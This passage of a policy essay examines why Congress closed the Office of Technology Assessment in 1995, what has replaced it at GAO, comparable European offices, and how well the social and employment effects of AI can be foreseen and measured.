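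Ten Democrats voted with Mack and ten Republicans voted against him, according to the Congressional Record (1995). If five of those Democrats had switched, the motion would have failed by 49 to 50. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, voted with Mack. The OTA's director, Roger Herdman, had gone to Specter's office in June to ask for help, as Steve Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*.

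A committee of members from both chambers then had to reconcile the two bills. All but one of its likely Republican members had already voted against the office, and on 27 July the committee agreed to close it. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from an association of social scientists, reports that the committee accepted the view of Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, that the office was "a luxury" the country could no longer afford.

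The bill to fund Congress included $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to the Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September. The House had offered $15 million to keep the work going, so closing the office saved about $9 million more in the first year than shrinking it would have. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because he objected to Congress funding itself before finishing its other spending bills. He signed a replacement in November, seven weeks after the OTA shut. Its staff had stayed to finish reports, and they photocopied some because there was no time to print them.

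### The case for closing it

Packard mainly argued that the office duplicated work Congress could get elsewhere. He said the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office both had science staff who "can do the same thing as OTA", and that Congress could also turn to the National Academy of Sciences. The complaint dated back to at least 1979, when Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, told the office that colleagues kept asking him why it existed.

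Some of the subjects did overlap, but the work was different. The National Academy usually brings experts together to agree on a recommendation, whereas the OTA gave members a choice of policies. The Senate refused the transfer because its committee thought the Research Service was unsuited to the work, which also undercut Packard's argument, since he expected the service to absorb it. And the House committee's bill gave the service no extra money for the job and cut the General Accounting Office by 15 per cent. Packard also opposed Houghton's transfer, which would have had one agency do the work instead of three, and this suggests that reducing the number of agencies was not his main concern.

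The complaint that the office was slow was fair. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House science committee, said reports often appeared after Congress had written the legislation. Herdman admitted this sometimes happened, though his staff would give interim findings or testify when asked. The delay mattered more because each Congress lasts only two years, so a chairman who requested a study in his first spring might not receive it until the next election campaign was under way.

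But the OTA's big studies had taken this long for years, and Congress had kept funding the office. Slowness helps explain why many members did not value the OTA, but not why Congress closed it in 1995.

The role of perceived bias is harder to judge, because a member who thought the OTA was biased had little reason to say so while Packard was winning with other arguments. Packard was the only person to speak against the OTA when the House debated the two proposals on 21 June, and he praised its "good, solid professionals". About thirty Republicans voted for the transfer the next day, including Henry Hyde, one of the best-known conservatives in the House. They would probably not have done so if their party had generally seen the office as a Democratic front. But Democrats had controlled the House throughout the OTA's life, so it had done most of its work there for Democratic chairmen, and a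 new Republican chairman had reason to see it as the Democrats' office.

The savings from closing the OTA were mostly symbolic. The office accounted for about 1 per cent of Congress's budget, and its $22 million was about a ninth of the $200 million that Republicans wanted to save. They cut far more from the General Accounting Office, but closing an office is easier to explain to voters than cutting a large agency by 15 per cent. Packard told members that the vote would show whether they were serious about shrinking their own agencies.

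### Too few friends

Other agencies faced the same pressure that year and survived, partly because members depended on them, whereas Congress could pass any bill without hearing from the OTA. The Congressional Research Service answered questions from everyone in Congress. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, had just acquired a legal duty to work out the burden that federal laws place on states. Immediately after the House rescued the OTA's work on 22 June, members began debating whether to give the budget office an extra $1.1 million, on the grounds that the law creating that duty would have "no teeth" without its estimates.

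An agency can also survive because voters care about it. In the same debate John Spratt, a South Carolina Democrat, explained why he was defending the American Folklife Center, a small archive in the Library of Congress. He had once voted against it, then returned to his office to find that a constituent who chaired its board had called. The OTA had admirers in universities and laboratories across the country, but few of them would call a congressman about it. After the Senate vote, AIP warned that the office would probably lose unless voters spoke up.

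The OTA's neutrality contributed to this isolation. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the OTA avoided taking sides because that was the best way to survive, whatever its staff privately believed. In his account, a president tends to reward advisers for loyalty because they serve one person. Congress has hundreds of members who disagree, and an office that sides with some of them makes enemies of others who also control its budget. The OTA's history from 1977 onwards fits his explanation well, since the office became safer once the board stopped interfering in appointments.

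The same caution gave nobody a strong reason to fight for the OTA, supporters told the *New York Times* in the office's last days (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). They said the new Republican chairmen and newly elected members knew little about the office because it kept its distance from most members. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said Gibbons, who by then was Clinton's science adviser.

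In October 2026 Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists went further, arguing that lack of demand closed the office. She relies mainly on the OTA's own archive, and much of the voting record supports her. Ten Senate Democrats helped to abolish the OTA, which they would not have done if most senators had relied on it. Its most active defenders in the House, such as Houghton, Oxley and George Brown, had worked with it. Brown, a California Democrat, had been involved since the hearings of the 1960s.

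But dozens of committees used the OTA every year, and a majority of the House voted to keep its work going, so Goldman's claim that too few members "ever used it" is too simple. Demand came mostly from senior members and committee staff, and many of those members lost their chairmanships in January 1995. Low demand also can't explain the timing, since the office was just as remote from ordinary members in 1985, and that remoteness led to its closure only when a new majority needed something to abolish.

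The OTA was also easy to close because its supporters had to win funding for it every year. In 1995 Congress stopped providing the money without repealing the 1972 law, which is still in force. By contrast, to end the genome institute's spending on ethics and law, opponents would have to persuade Congress to change a statute or abolish the institute.

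## Has anything replaced it, and why have similar offices survived abroad?

Congress could reopen the OTA just by funding it. Instead, it has built up a science team inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that was called the General Accounting Office in 1995. The team does much of the OTA's old work and answers questions faster, but a House committee has twice voted to cut the GAO's budget, for reasons that have little to do with technology. In Europe, several parliaments have kept offices like the OTA for more than thirty years, while Denmark and Flanders gave theirs up.

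### The auditors' science team

GAO started doing technology assessments in 2002 and had produced only 16 by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2019 it set up a team of 49 people called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team's current size is uncertain. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a progress report to Congress, projected 175 staff for that year, but a 2026 Transformer article, *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, puts the number at "more than 100". GAO as a whole has been losing staff, so the team may never have reached 175.

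From 2019 to February 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments, or about five a year. It also published 53 "spotlights", two-page summaries that usually take three months to produce. Like the OTA's reports, the assessments offer policy options rather than a recommendation.

In April 2026 GAO's acting head listed 44 assessments, finished or under way, in testimony to the Senate (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight are about AI, including three on generative AI and one on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity assessment began in May 2026, according to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in a database shared by European parliamentary offices. Only one of the eight titles, on the environmental and human effects of generative AI, is plainly about consequences for society at large, and none mentions jobs. GAO's other teams do some of this work,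 and the agency has issued more than 60 audit reports since 2018 on the government's use of AI and its wider implications.

The best evidence that Congress uses the team's work comes from its informal advice. In 2023 and 2024 the team and other GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and five members' offices. On several important AI bills they advised committee staff for six months before the committee voted, sometimes replying within 24 hours. Congress was therefore using their advice before committee votes, the stage where the OTA was weakest. However, the only account comes from GAO, which doesn't identify any clause that changed as a result.

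There is more evidence for GAO as a whole. Brown counted over 30 provisions in the 2026 spending bills that drew on its findings. But her examples from recent laws mostly concern things such as Medicaid and payments to dead people, so GAO's auditors deserve most of the credit.

The auditors also have an advantage over the technology assessors. When GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the law requires the agency to tell Congress in writing what it has done about it. By early 2025 the science team's audits had produced 210 recommendations, of which agencies had accepted 194 and carried out 94. No such count is possible for the technology assessments, because they offer options that nobody is required to answer.

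### The vote to halve GAO's budget

In June 2025 a House Appropriations subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to cut GAO's budget from $811.9 million to $415 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The full committee approved the bill 34 to 28. Gene Dodaro, GAO's head at the time, warned that the agency would lose at least 2,200 people, or 63 per cent of its workforce. He said it would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and might have to end technology assessment.

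Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, said the cut would "curtail the agency’s self-directed, liberal initiatives", according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), an article for a group that wants the OTA back. Democrats thought the real motive was anger at GAO for investigating whether the White House had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. Dodaro replied that Congress had requested or required 95 per cent of GAO's work. The science team is more open to Cole's complaint than the rest of GAO, because it often starts assessments on its own initiative so that they can serve several committees at once.

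The cut did not become law. The Senate's committee passed its own bill by 26 to 1, and the final act of 12 November 2025, which ended a government shutdown, kept GAO's funding at its 2024 level of $811.9 million, so inflation has reduced what it buys. Brown asked for 5.9 per cent more money for 2027, but the request still assumed a workforce a tenth smaller than at the end of fiscal 2024.

House appropriators tried again in May 2026, approving a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million for 2027, a cut of 24.6 per cent. They voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to add money. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* summary estimates that the cut would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. By 30 July neither the full House nor the Senate committee had acted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

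Placing technology assessment inside a large agency therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. GAO works for the leaders of over 90 per cent of Congress's standing committees, which probably helped it survive in 2025. But its science team could lose its funding in a dispute over the president's spending powers that does not involve the team's work.

### Plans for something new

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946) with three other Democrats and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026), a press release from the office of Rep. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, quotes Takano saying that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future".

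The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). They would bring current knowledge of AI, but a member of Congress could reasonably wonder how frankly an engineer would assess a company she was about to rejoin.

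The two-week rule is a response to the complaint that the OTA was slow. But Congress already gets quick answers from GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It lacks an office whose main job is long studies of where a technology is heading, and a small staff with a two-week deadline might never find time for them.

The bill specifies no funding. Takano, Beyer and colleagues (2025) had asked for $6 million to restart the OTA in 2026, and they noted in their letter that a committee had approved an earlier attempt but the final law left it out. The House also approved $6 million in 2019, which was left out of the final law too. GAO's pay and benefits cost about $221,000 per employee in 2026, so $6 million would pay for about 27 people, compared with the OTA's 190. The bill was introduced with two months left in that Congress, and it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it.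 The 2022 version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022).

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, has drafted two alternatives. One, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's science team into law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year. At GAO's average cost, that would pay for about 60 people. The team has more than 100, so GAO would have to use money from its general budget to keep the rest.

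The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science and technology adviser. The leaders of the House and Senate would choose the adviser for a renewable five-year term from among three employees of the Congressional Research Service and three members of GAO's science team. Any member of Congress could ask for an assessment, which would fix one of the OTA's main weaknesses. But either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution, so a new House majority could do so without the Senate's agreement. The draft does not specify an amount of funding.

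Both drafts were still looking for sponsors in July 2026.

### The case against a new office

Opponents of a new office can point to a 2019 review that Congress requested from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit. The review found gaps in four of the six kinds of science support it examined, including short reports and looking ahead to future technologies. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding an advisory office. Takano (2024) told House appropriators that Congress had done only the first. GAO says it has now substantially closed all four gaps, but this is its own assessment.

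The review is weaker evidence against reviving the OTA than it first appears. Its panel did not evaluate that option, because Congress had been building up GAO instead since 2002. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reports that Michael McCord, a panel member, also said it had weighed heavily that Congress had managed without the OTA for 25 years. Those years show that Congress can pass laws without the office, but not whether the laws were worse as a result.

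McCord also said that GAO was designed to look backward. GAO has since tried to correct this with a series of papers on technological trends. The second, in April 2026, covered neural implants, general-purpose robots and orbital debris. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA.

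The current bill's budget may be too small, but even a full-sized office would cost little by Congress's standards. Zach Graves, who has argued for a new office since 2018, thinks an equivalent of the OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year, about 17 times the $6 million Takano requested. A much smaller office might struggle to win enough users to protect it. By comparison, Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in a year, and Meta spent $26 million. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn complains that AI companies' lobbyists are already offering members draft bills.

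Extending GAO's team and giving it a secure legal basis would probably bring Congress more useful work in the next two years than starting again with a separate office that has no money. The case for a separate office would be stronger if Congress were willing to fund it properly.

### Six offices in Europe

European parliaments began copying the OTA in the 1980s, and most of their versions were much smaller. The times in this table are typical rather than guaranteed, and the last column is a judgement.

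| Office | Who governs it | Who pays | How fast it answers | Who would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 1989 | MPs, peers and outside scientists | Parliament | Three or four months for a short briefing | Members and committee staff in both houses; universities |
| Germany: Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, 1990 | The research committee, with one member from each party group | The Bundestag, through a contract | Up to two years for a full study; months for a background paper | Committees, especially opposition members |
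| Netherlands: Rathenau Institute, 1986 | An independent board | The education ministry | Weeks for a note before a debate; a year or more for a study | Members, ministries and journalists |
| European Parliament: Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, 1987 | Members from its committees | The Parliament | About a year for a study; less for a two-page note | The committees, though they have other researchers |
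| Denmark: Board of Technology, 1986 | A board partly chosen by the science minister | A yearly government grant, until 2012 | Several months for a citizens' conference | Citizens' groups and researchers |
| Flanders: Institute Society and Technology, 2000 | Equal numbers of members and outside experts | The Flemish Parliament, until 2012 | About a year for a study | Members on its board and researchers |

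The British office began as a charity because the government would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in the 1990s, after members had had a few years to see whether it was useful, and made the office permanent in 2001. It is known for four-page briefings, which members can read shortly before a debate. Doctoral students write many of them during three-month placements funded by research councils.

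Germany's office most closely resembles the OTA. The Bundestag contracts the work to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for five years at a time, and the party groups normally choose the subjects by consensus. An opposition party can therefore get a study that the government might prefer not to see. The office published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch, according to Transformer. GAO published its first full assessments of generative AI in 2024.

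Denmark's Board had the most original method, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts for several days and then wrote its own recommendations. After the first such conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament kept genetically engineered animals out of a national research programme, a more direct effect than most of the OTA's reports had. Even so, in late 2011 a new centre-left government proposed ending the Board's grant, and the Board became a private foundation that now has to find its own projects and funding.

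The Flemish Parliament closed its institute at the end of 2012, during another round of budget cuts. Half of the institute's board were members of that parliament.

### Which explanations for 1995 hold up?

Slowness is the weakest explanation for the OTA's closure. A full German study takes about as long as the OTA's did, yet the Bundestag has kept its office for 36 years. The office can also write shorter papers when members are in a hurry, which may have helped it survive.

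A change of majority is a better explanation, although not a sufficient one. The American and Danish offices both lost their funding within a year of a new majority taking power, on the right in the United States and on the left in Denmark. But Britain and Germany have kept their offices through several changes of government, and Flanders closed its institute under a coalition that had been in office since 2009. Closure therefore did not require party hostility, which fits the view that complaints of bias were secondary in 1995.

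The European cases only partly support the Federation of American Scientists' argument that the OTA closed for lack of demand. Britain's office writes for every member of Parliament and has survived, as that argument would suggest. But having members on the board did not create enough demand in Flanders, and the European Parliament keeps its panel even though it has a large research service and could manage without the panel.

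Survival also depended partly on how easily a government or parliament could cut the money. The OTA, the Danish Board and the Flemish institute were separate bodies whose closure produced a visible saving. The British office and the European Parliament's panel are small parts of larger parliamentary services, so closing them would save little and attract less notice. Germany's office has a contract that gives it several years' security at a time. The Dutch institute is the exception, because it has survived as a separate body that depends on a ministry, as the Danish Board did. However, it also studies how the Dutch science system works, which gives the ministry its own reason to keep funding it.

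## Can the effects of AI be foreseen well enough to act on?

Technology offices and company research institutes can only advise on effects that someone can foresee or measure. So far, forecasts about AI and jobs have been unreliable about timing, though the deadline for the most alarming one is still years away. Developers can measure how people use AI almost as it happens, but they can learn little about jobs or pay from those measurements. Governments and companies can still act sensibly, because some precautions are cheap enough to be worth taking even when the risk is very uncertain.

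### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and easy to change, people usually know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow".

Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but too much else depends on cars for anyone to change them quickly.

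Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He thought it was hopeless to rely on better prediction, as most attempts to escape the dilemma do. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes his recommendations to keep several technical options open and to prefer those with low fixed costs. It also describes his studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, which were hard to correct because they took years to build, needed huge investment and left little room to change course.

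Some decisions about AI are much easier to correct than others. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it offers only through its own service, but it cannot recall published weights. An insurer that gives its clerks an AI assistant can take it away next month, but if it dismisses the clerks and stops training new ones, it may need years to rebuild the team. Collingridge also warned that competition makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design instead of exploring others.

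Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor. But he points out that ignorance is rarely complete. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. He concludes that developers should pursue some options that are easy to correct, but he doesn't require every technology to be.

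This version of the advice is more practical and requires less of forecasters. They need to be right often enough to tell cheap precautions from expensive ones, but they don't need to know what AI will do to the economy in 2035.

### The 47 per cent estimate

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning specialists judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations. They trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations, based on how much each required skills such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The 47 per cent was the share of workers in occupations that scored above 0.7 out of 1.

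Since 2013, American employment has grown from about 136 million jobs to nearly 160 million. Unemployment fell from an average of more than 7 per cent that year to 4.2 per cent in June 2026. Frey and Osborne were estimating which jobs computers could do, and said they were not predicting how many would disappear. Their two decades also run until 2033, so it would be unfair to call the estimate a failed forecast on this evidence alone. But many people quoted the figure as a prediction of mass unemployment, and a government that had prepared for that by 2023 would have wasted its money.

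The answer also depended heavily on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, working for the OECD, put the American figure at 9 per cent by looking at the tasks that individual workers did, which vary a great deal within an occupation.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has proved less accurate than their headline number. They gave restaurant cooks a 96 per cent chance of being automatable and software developers about 4 per cent. Restaurants still employ cooks, while software has become one of the main uses of AI. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 4 per cent of American employment but roughly 30 per cent of the use of Claude, according to Anthropic (2026). A government that had used the ranking to plan retraining would have moved workers out of cooking and into programming.

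### Half of entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he had expected.

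Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, collected those remarks and then tested for an effect in the group where it was most likely to appear, graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They used the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

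Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduates' unemployment and no significant rise relative to either group. Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but aren't actively looking, so the researchers added these people to the count. This raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in 2026.

Other evidence is less reassuring. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that new graduates have a higher unemployment rate than workers overall. One engineering graduate had sent about 450 applications and done 19 interviews without an offer. Fairlie and Wu also list several studies, including one by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, that found sizeable falls in hiring, employment or other measures in occupations exposed to AI.

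These findings could all be right, partly because employers tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that managers now look more for judgement and autonomy in new staff than for technical knowledge, which makes it harder for beginners to get hired. But hiring has been weak across the economy for reasons that may have little to do with AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* that employers were adding only about 50,000 jobs a month by November 2026.

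It is also too early for the survey to test Amodei's warning properly. Suppose it reaches 1,000 such graduates a month and 8 per cent of them are unemployed. Over three months, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about half a percentage point, and the difference between two summers by about 0.7 points. A rise would have to reach about 1.4 points to be distinguishable from chance.

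If AI were to eliminate half of entry-level jobs at an even pace over five years, a tenth of them would have gone by May 2026, and the survey would almost certainly have picked that up. But the losses might instead double every year. If x is the percentage lost in the first year, then

x + 2x + 4x + 8x + 16x = 50, so x ≈ 1.6.

A loss of 1.6 per cent would be hard to detect, especially if some of the graduates who missed out took other jobs or went back to university. More than half of the total loss would fall in the fifth year. The 2026 figures are therefore good evidence against a steady collapse, but not against one that starts slowly.

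Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has made a forecast that will be easier to check. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, reports his view that AI has not yet taken people's jobs and still mostly increases what skilled workers can do. He limited this judgement to 12 months and named two signs that would show it was out of date: unemployment rising faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, and human expertise becoming less valuable when people work with AI agents. McCrory accepts that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in exposed occupations, but attributes part of this to the general slowdown in hiring since 2022.

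A company that sells AI stands to gain from this conclusion, although its own chief executive has given the most prominent warning on the other side. Anyone with access to government statistics can check the first sign in 2027.

### Asking researchers to look ahead

AI researchers have not proved good at foreseeing the social effects of their work, though they may know that work better than any economist does. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper at its 2020 meeting to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad.

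*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out. A quarter of theory papers did so, which the conference allowed. Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, though counting words is a crude way to measure balance. In a small survey the paper cites, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement.

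*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines a random sample of 300 such statements. Of these, 24 per cent discussed bias and 30 per cent efficiency, but only 6.3 per cent mentioned effects on employment or work. Some authors wrote that their research had no negative effects, and others that its consequences were too difficult to foresee.

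The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis, and they discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. These were sensible subjects, and misuse and energy use remain serious concerns. But employment was not a main subject, though it became one of the biggest public worries about GPT-3's successors.

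In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that also covered topics such as reproducibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), who chaired the programme that year, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom to choose where to discuss these issues. An author could now answer "no" to the question about negative effects without risking rejection for that answer. Any discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs extended by a page to make room.

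Most authors dropped the statement once it was no longer compulsory. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found some discussion of social impact in 768 papers, or 32.9 per cent. Of the 231 papers they read closely, 11 per cent proposed a way to reduce the harm described, and five (2.2 per cent) had put one into practice. If the sample was typical, about 17 papers in the whole conference had done so. Under the current NeurIPS handbook (2026), the checklist is still compulsory and the separate section is still optional.

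Ashurst and colleagues rightly say that one year, with very little guidance, is not enough to judge what such statements could achieve. The rule did prompt some people to think. But authors wrote their statements after finishing the research, when they had few choices left, whereas the visitors in the laboratory studies asked scientists about their choices week after week during the work. Authors also had good reason to play down any harm, while critics of the genome programme had worried that speculation about consequences would exaggerate it. And somebody who proves theorems about optimisation has no special knowledge of how employers will use them.

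### Counting what people do with AI

A developer that cannot predict how people will use its models can still quickly find out how they are using them. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to do this. In its agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic describes such data as an "early warning signal" of disruption.

The method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the paper behind the first edition, lets the company study a million conversations without its staff reading them. If a teacher asks Claude to write a quiz on photosynthesis, another copy of Claude compares the conversation with the tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and picks the closest match, perhaps "prepare and administer tests". The analysts receive the labels in aggregate and count a task only if it appears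 in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. They can add up the tasks that belong to each occupation and compare the total with the occupation's share of employment.

In January, Anthropic (2026) extended the method by having Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each anonymised conversation, such as whether the task succeeded and how much freedom the user gave Claude. The June edition added continuous sampling, which can reveal changes from hour to hour. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

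The index also shows how people divide work with Claude. For a blog post or article, a typical user of the chat product exchanges 13 rounds of messages with Claude. In Claude Code, where the model works more independently, the typical user gives one instruction. Such findings could help a developer decide which product to study more closely, or a university decide what to teach.

These figures describe one company's customers, not the whole economy. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) applies a similar method to about 790,000 public chatbot conversations and finds less use for education and more for protective services, such as policing and security, than Anthropic did.

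Even a perfect count of tasks would not be enough to determine what happens to jobs. Two publishers could each have five editors, who each handle eight manuscripts a month with Claude's help and would handle four without it. The first publisher might have had five editors before and doubled its output, while the second had ten and dismissed half of them. Their conversations with Claude could be identical, so analyzing them would not reveal the five lost jobs. Pay is just as hard to infer, since editors who handle twice as many manuscripts might earn more, or might earn less because more unemployed editors are competing for their jobs.

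Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot be certain what job a user has. A request for a photosynthesis quiz might have come from a parent.

Since April 2026 the company has tried to fill some of these gaps with a survey, which it links to usage through a system designed to protect privacy. The linked results cover about 9,700 users. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do and were the most worried about losing their jobs. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This optimism may be justified, but the survey includes only people who still use Claude regularly, so it would miss a clerk who lost her job to an AI system and stopped using Claude.

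Researchers studying employment have to combine usage records with other data. McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff identified the occupations whose tasks people most often automate with Claude, and found that unemployment had not risen faster in them than in other occupations. But government employment figures take weeks to arrive, and random variation hides small effects, so this part of the warning system is no faster than the surveys it depends on.

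### Acting before the forecasters agree

Scenarios are a more modest form of foresight. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an online model based on a technical report by Korinek and colleagues, calculates what the American economy might look like in 2030 from readers' own assumptions about AI's abilities and how widely firms adopt it. If growth reaches about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer while society as a whole becomes far richer. The model can't predict which of these will happen, but it can help people see what to prepare for, which in the fast case is mainly sharing the gains.

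Decision-makers may not need to know which scenario is right. Suppose a state fears that AI will eliminate many entry-level jobs. It could start a retraining and hiring scheme now for $100 million, which would prevent $400 million of harm if the losses came. Or it could spend $5 million preparing the scheme and launch it only if jobs began to disappear. The later start would prevent only $300 million of harm. The table shows the state's net gain in millions of dollars.

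| Choice | If the losses come | If they don't | Better than doing nothing if the chance of losses is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the scheme now | 400 − 100 = 300 | −100 | 25% |
| Prepare, then wait | 300 − 100 − 5 = 195 | −5 | 2.5% |

Starting now is better than preparing only if the chance is above 47.5 per cent, so an official who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent should both prepare. These figures are invented, and Croy's objection still applies, because the state needs a rough idea of each of them. The state also needs to notice the losses in time, so better measurement makes waiting safer. If it noticed so late that the scheme prevented only $150 million of harm, preparing would be the best choice only when the chance was between 10 and about 27 per cent.

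American law already provides a response to ordinary recessions that doesn't require anyone to predict them or persuade a legislature to act during them. When claims for unemployment benefit in a state reach 5 per cent of insured workers, and are at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years, the state must offer up to 13 more weeks of payments.

This rule would largely miss the people in Amodei's warning, though, because most new graduates have not worked long enough to qualify for unemployment benefit and so don't count towards the 5 per cent. A scheme for them would need a measure closer to Fairlie and Wu's, which includes graduates who want work but aren't looking. Because the survey is noisy, a threshold low enough to catch early losses would sometimes trigger the scheme by mistake. On the invented figures, each launch in response to real losses would gain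 $200 million and each false alarm would cost $100 million, so the state would still gain overall if it had fewer than two false alarms for every real one.

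## Has such research changed what AI companies do?

AI companies have changed their products after studying how people use them, but the documented changes are small, and usually the only evidence that the research caused them is the company's own account. Research that threatened a launch or a reputation has more often ended in a dispute about why the researcher left. The clearest reversal of a plan was at Meta, a social media company, after a leak to a newspaper.

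### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI presented a voice mode that could sound warm, amused or concerned. The feature prompted the company's first study of how its chatbot affects users' emotions, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* describes two studies that the company and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025. For the first, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and compared the results with surveys of users. For the second, MIT researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 adults to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks.

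Emotional conversations were rare, and made up much of the usage only for a small group of heavy voice users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. People who used it for longer each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it, but they chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. One of the MIT researchers cautioned against concluding that heavier use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Even so, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing research that links its own product to loneliness.

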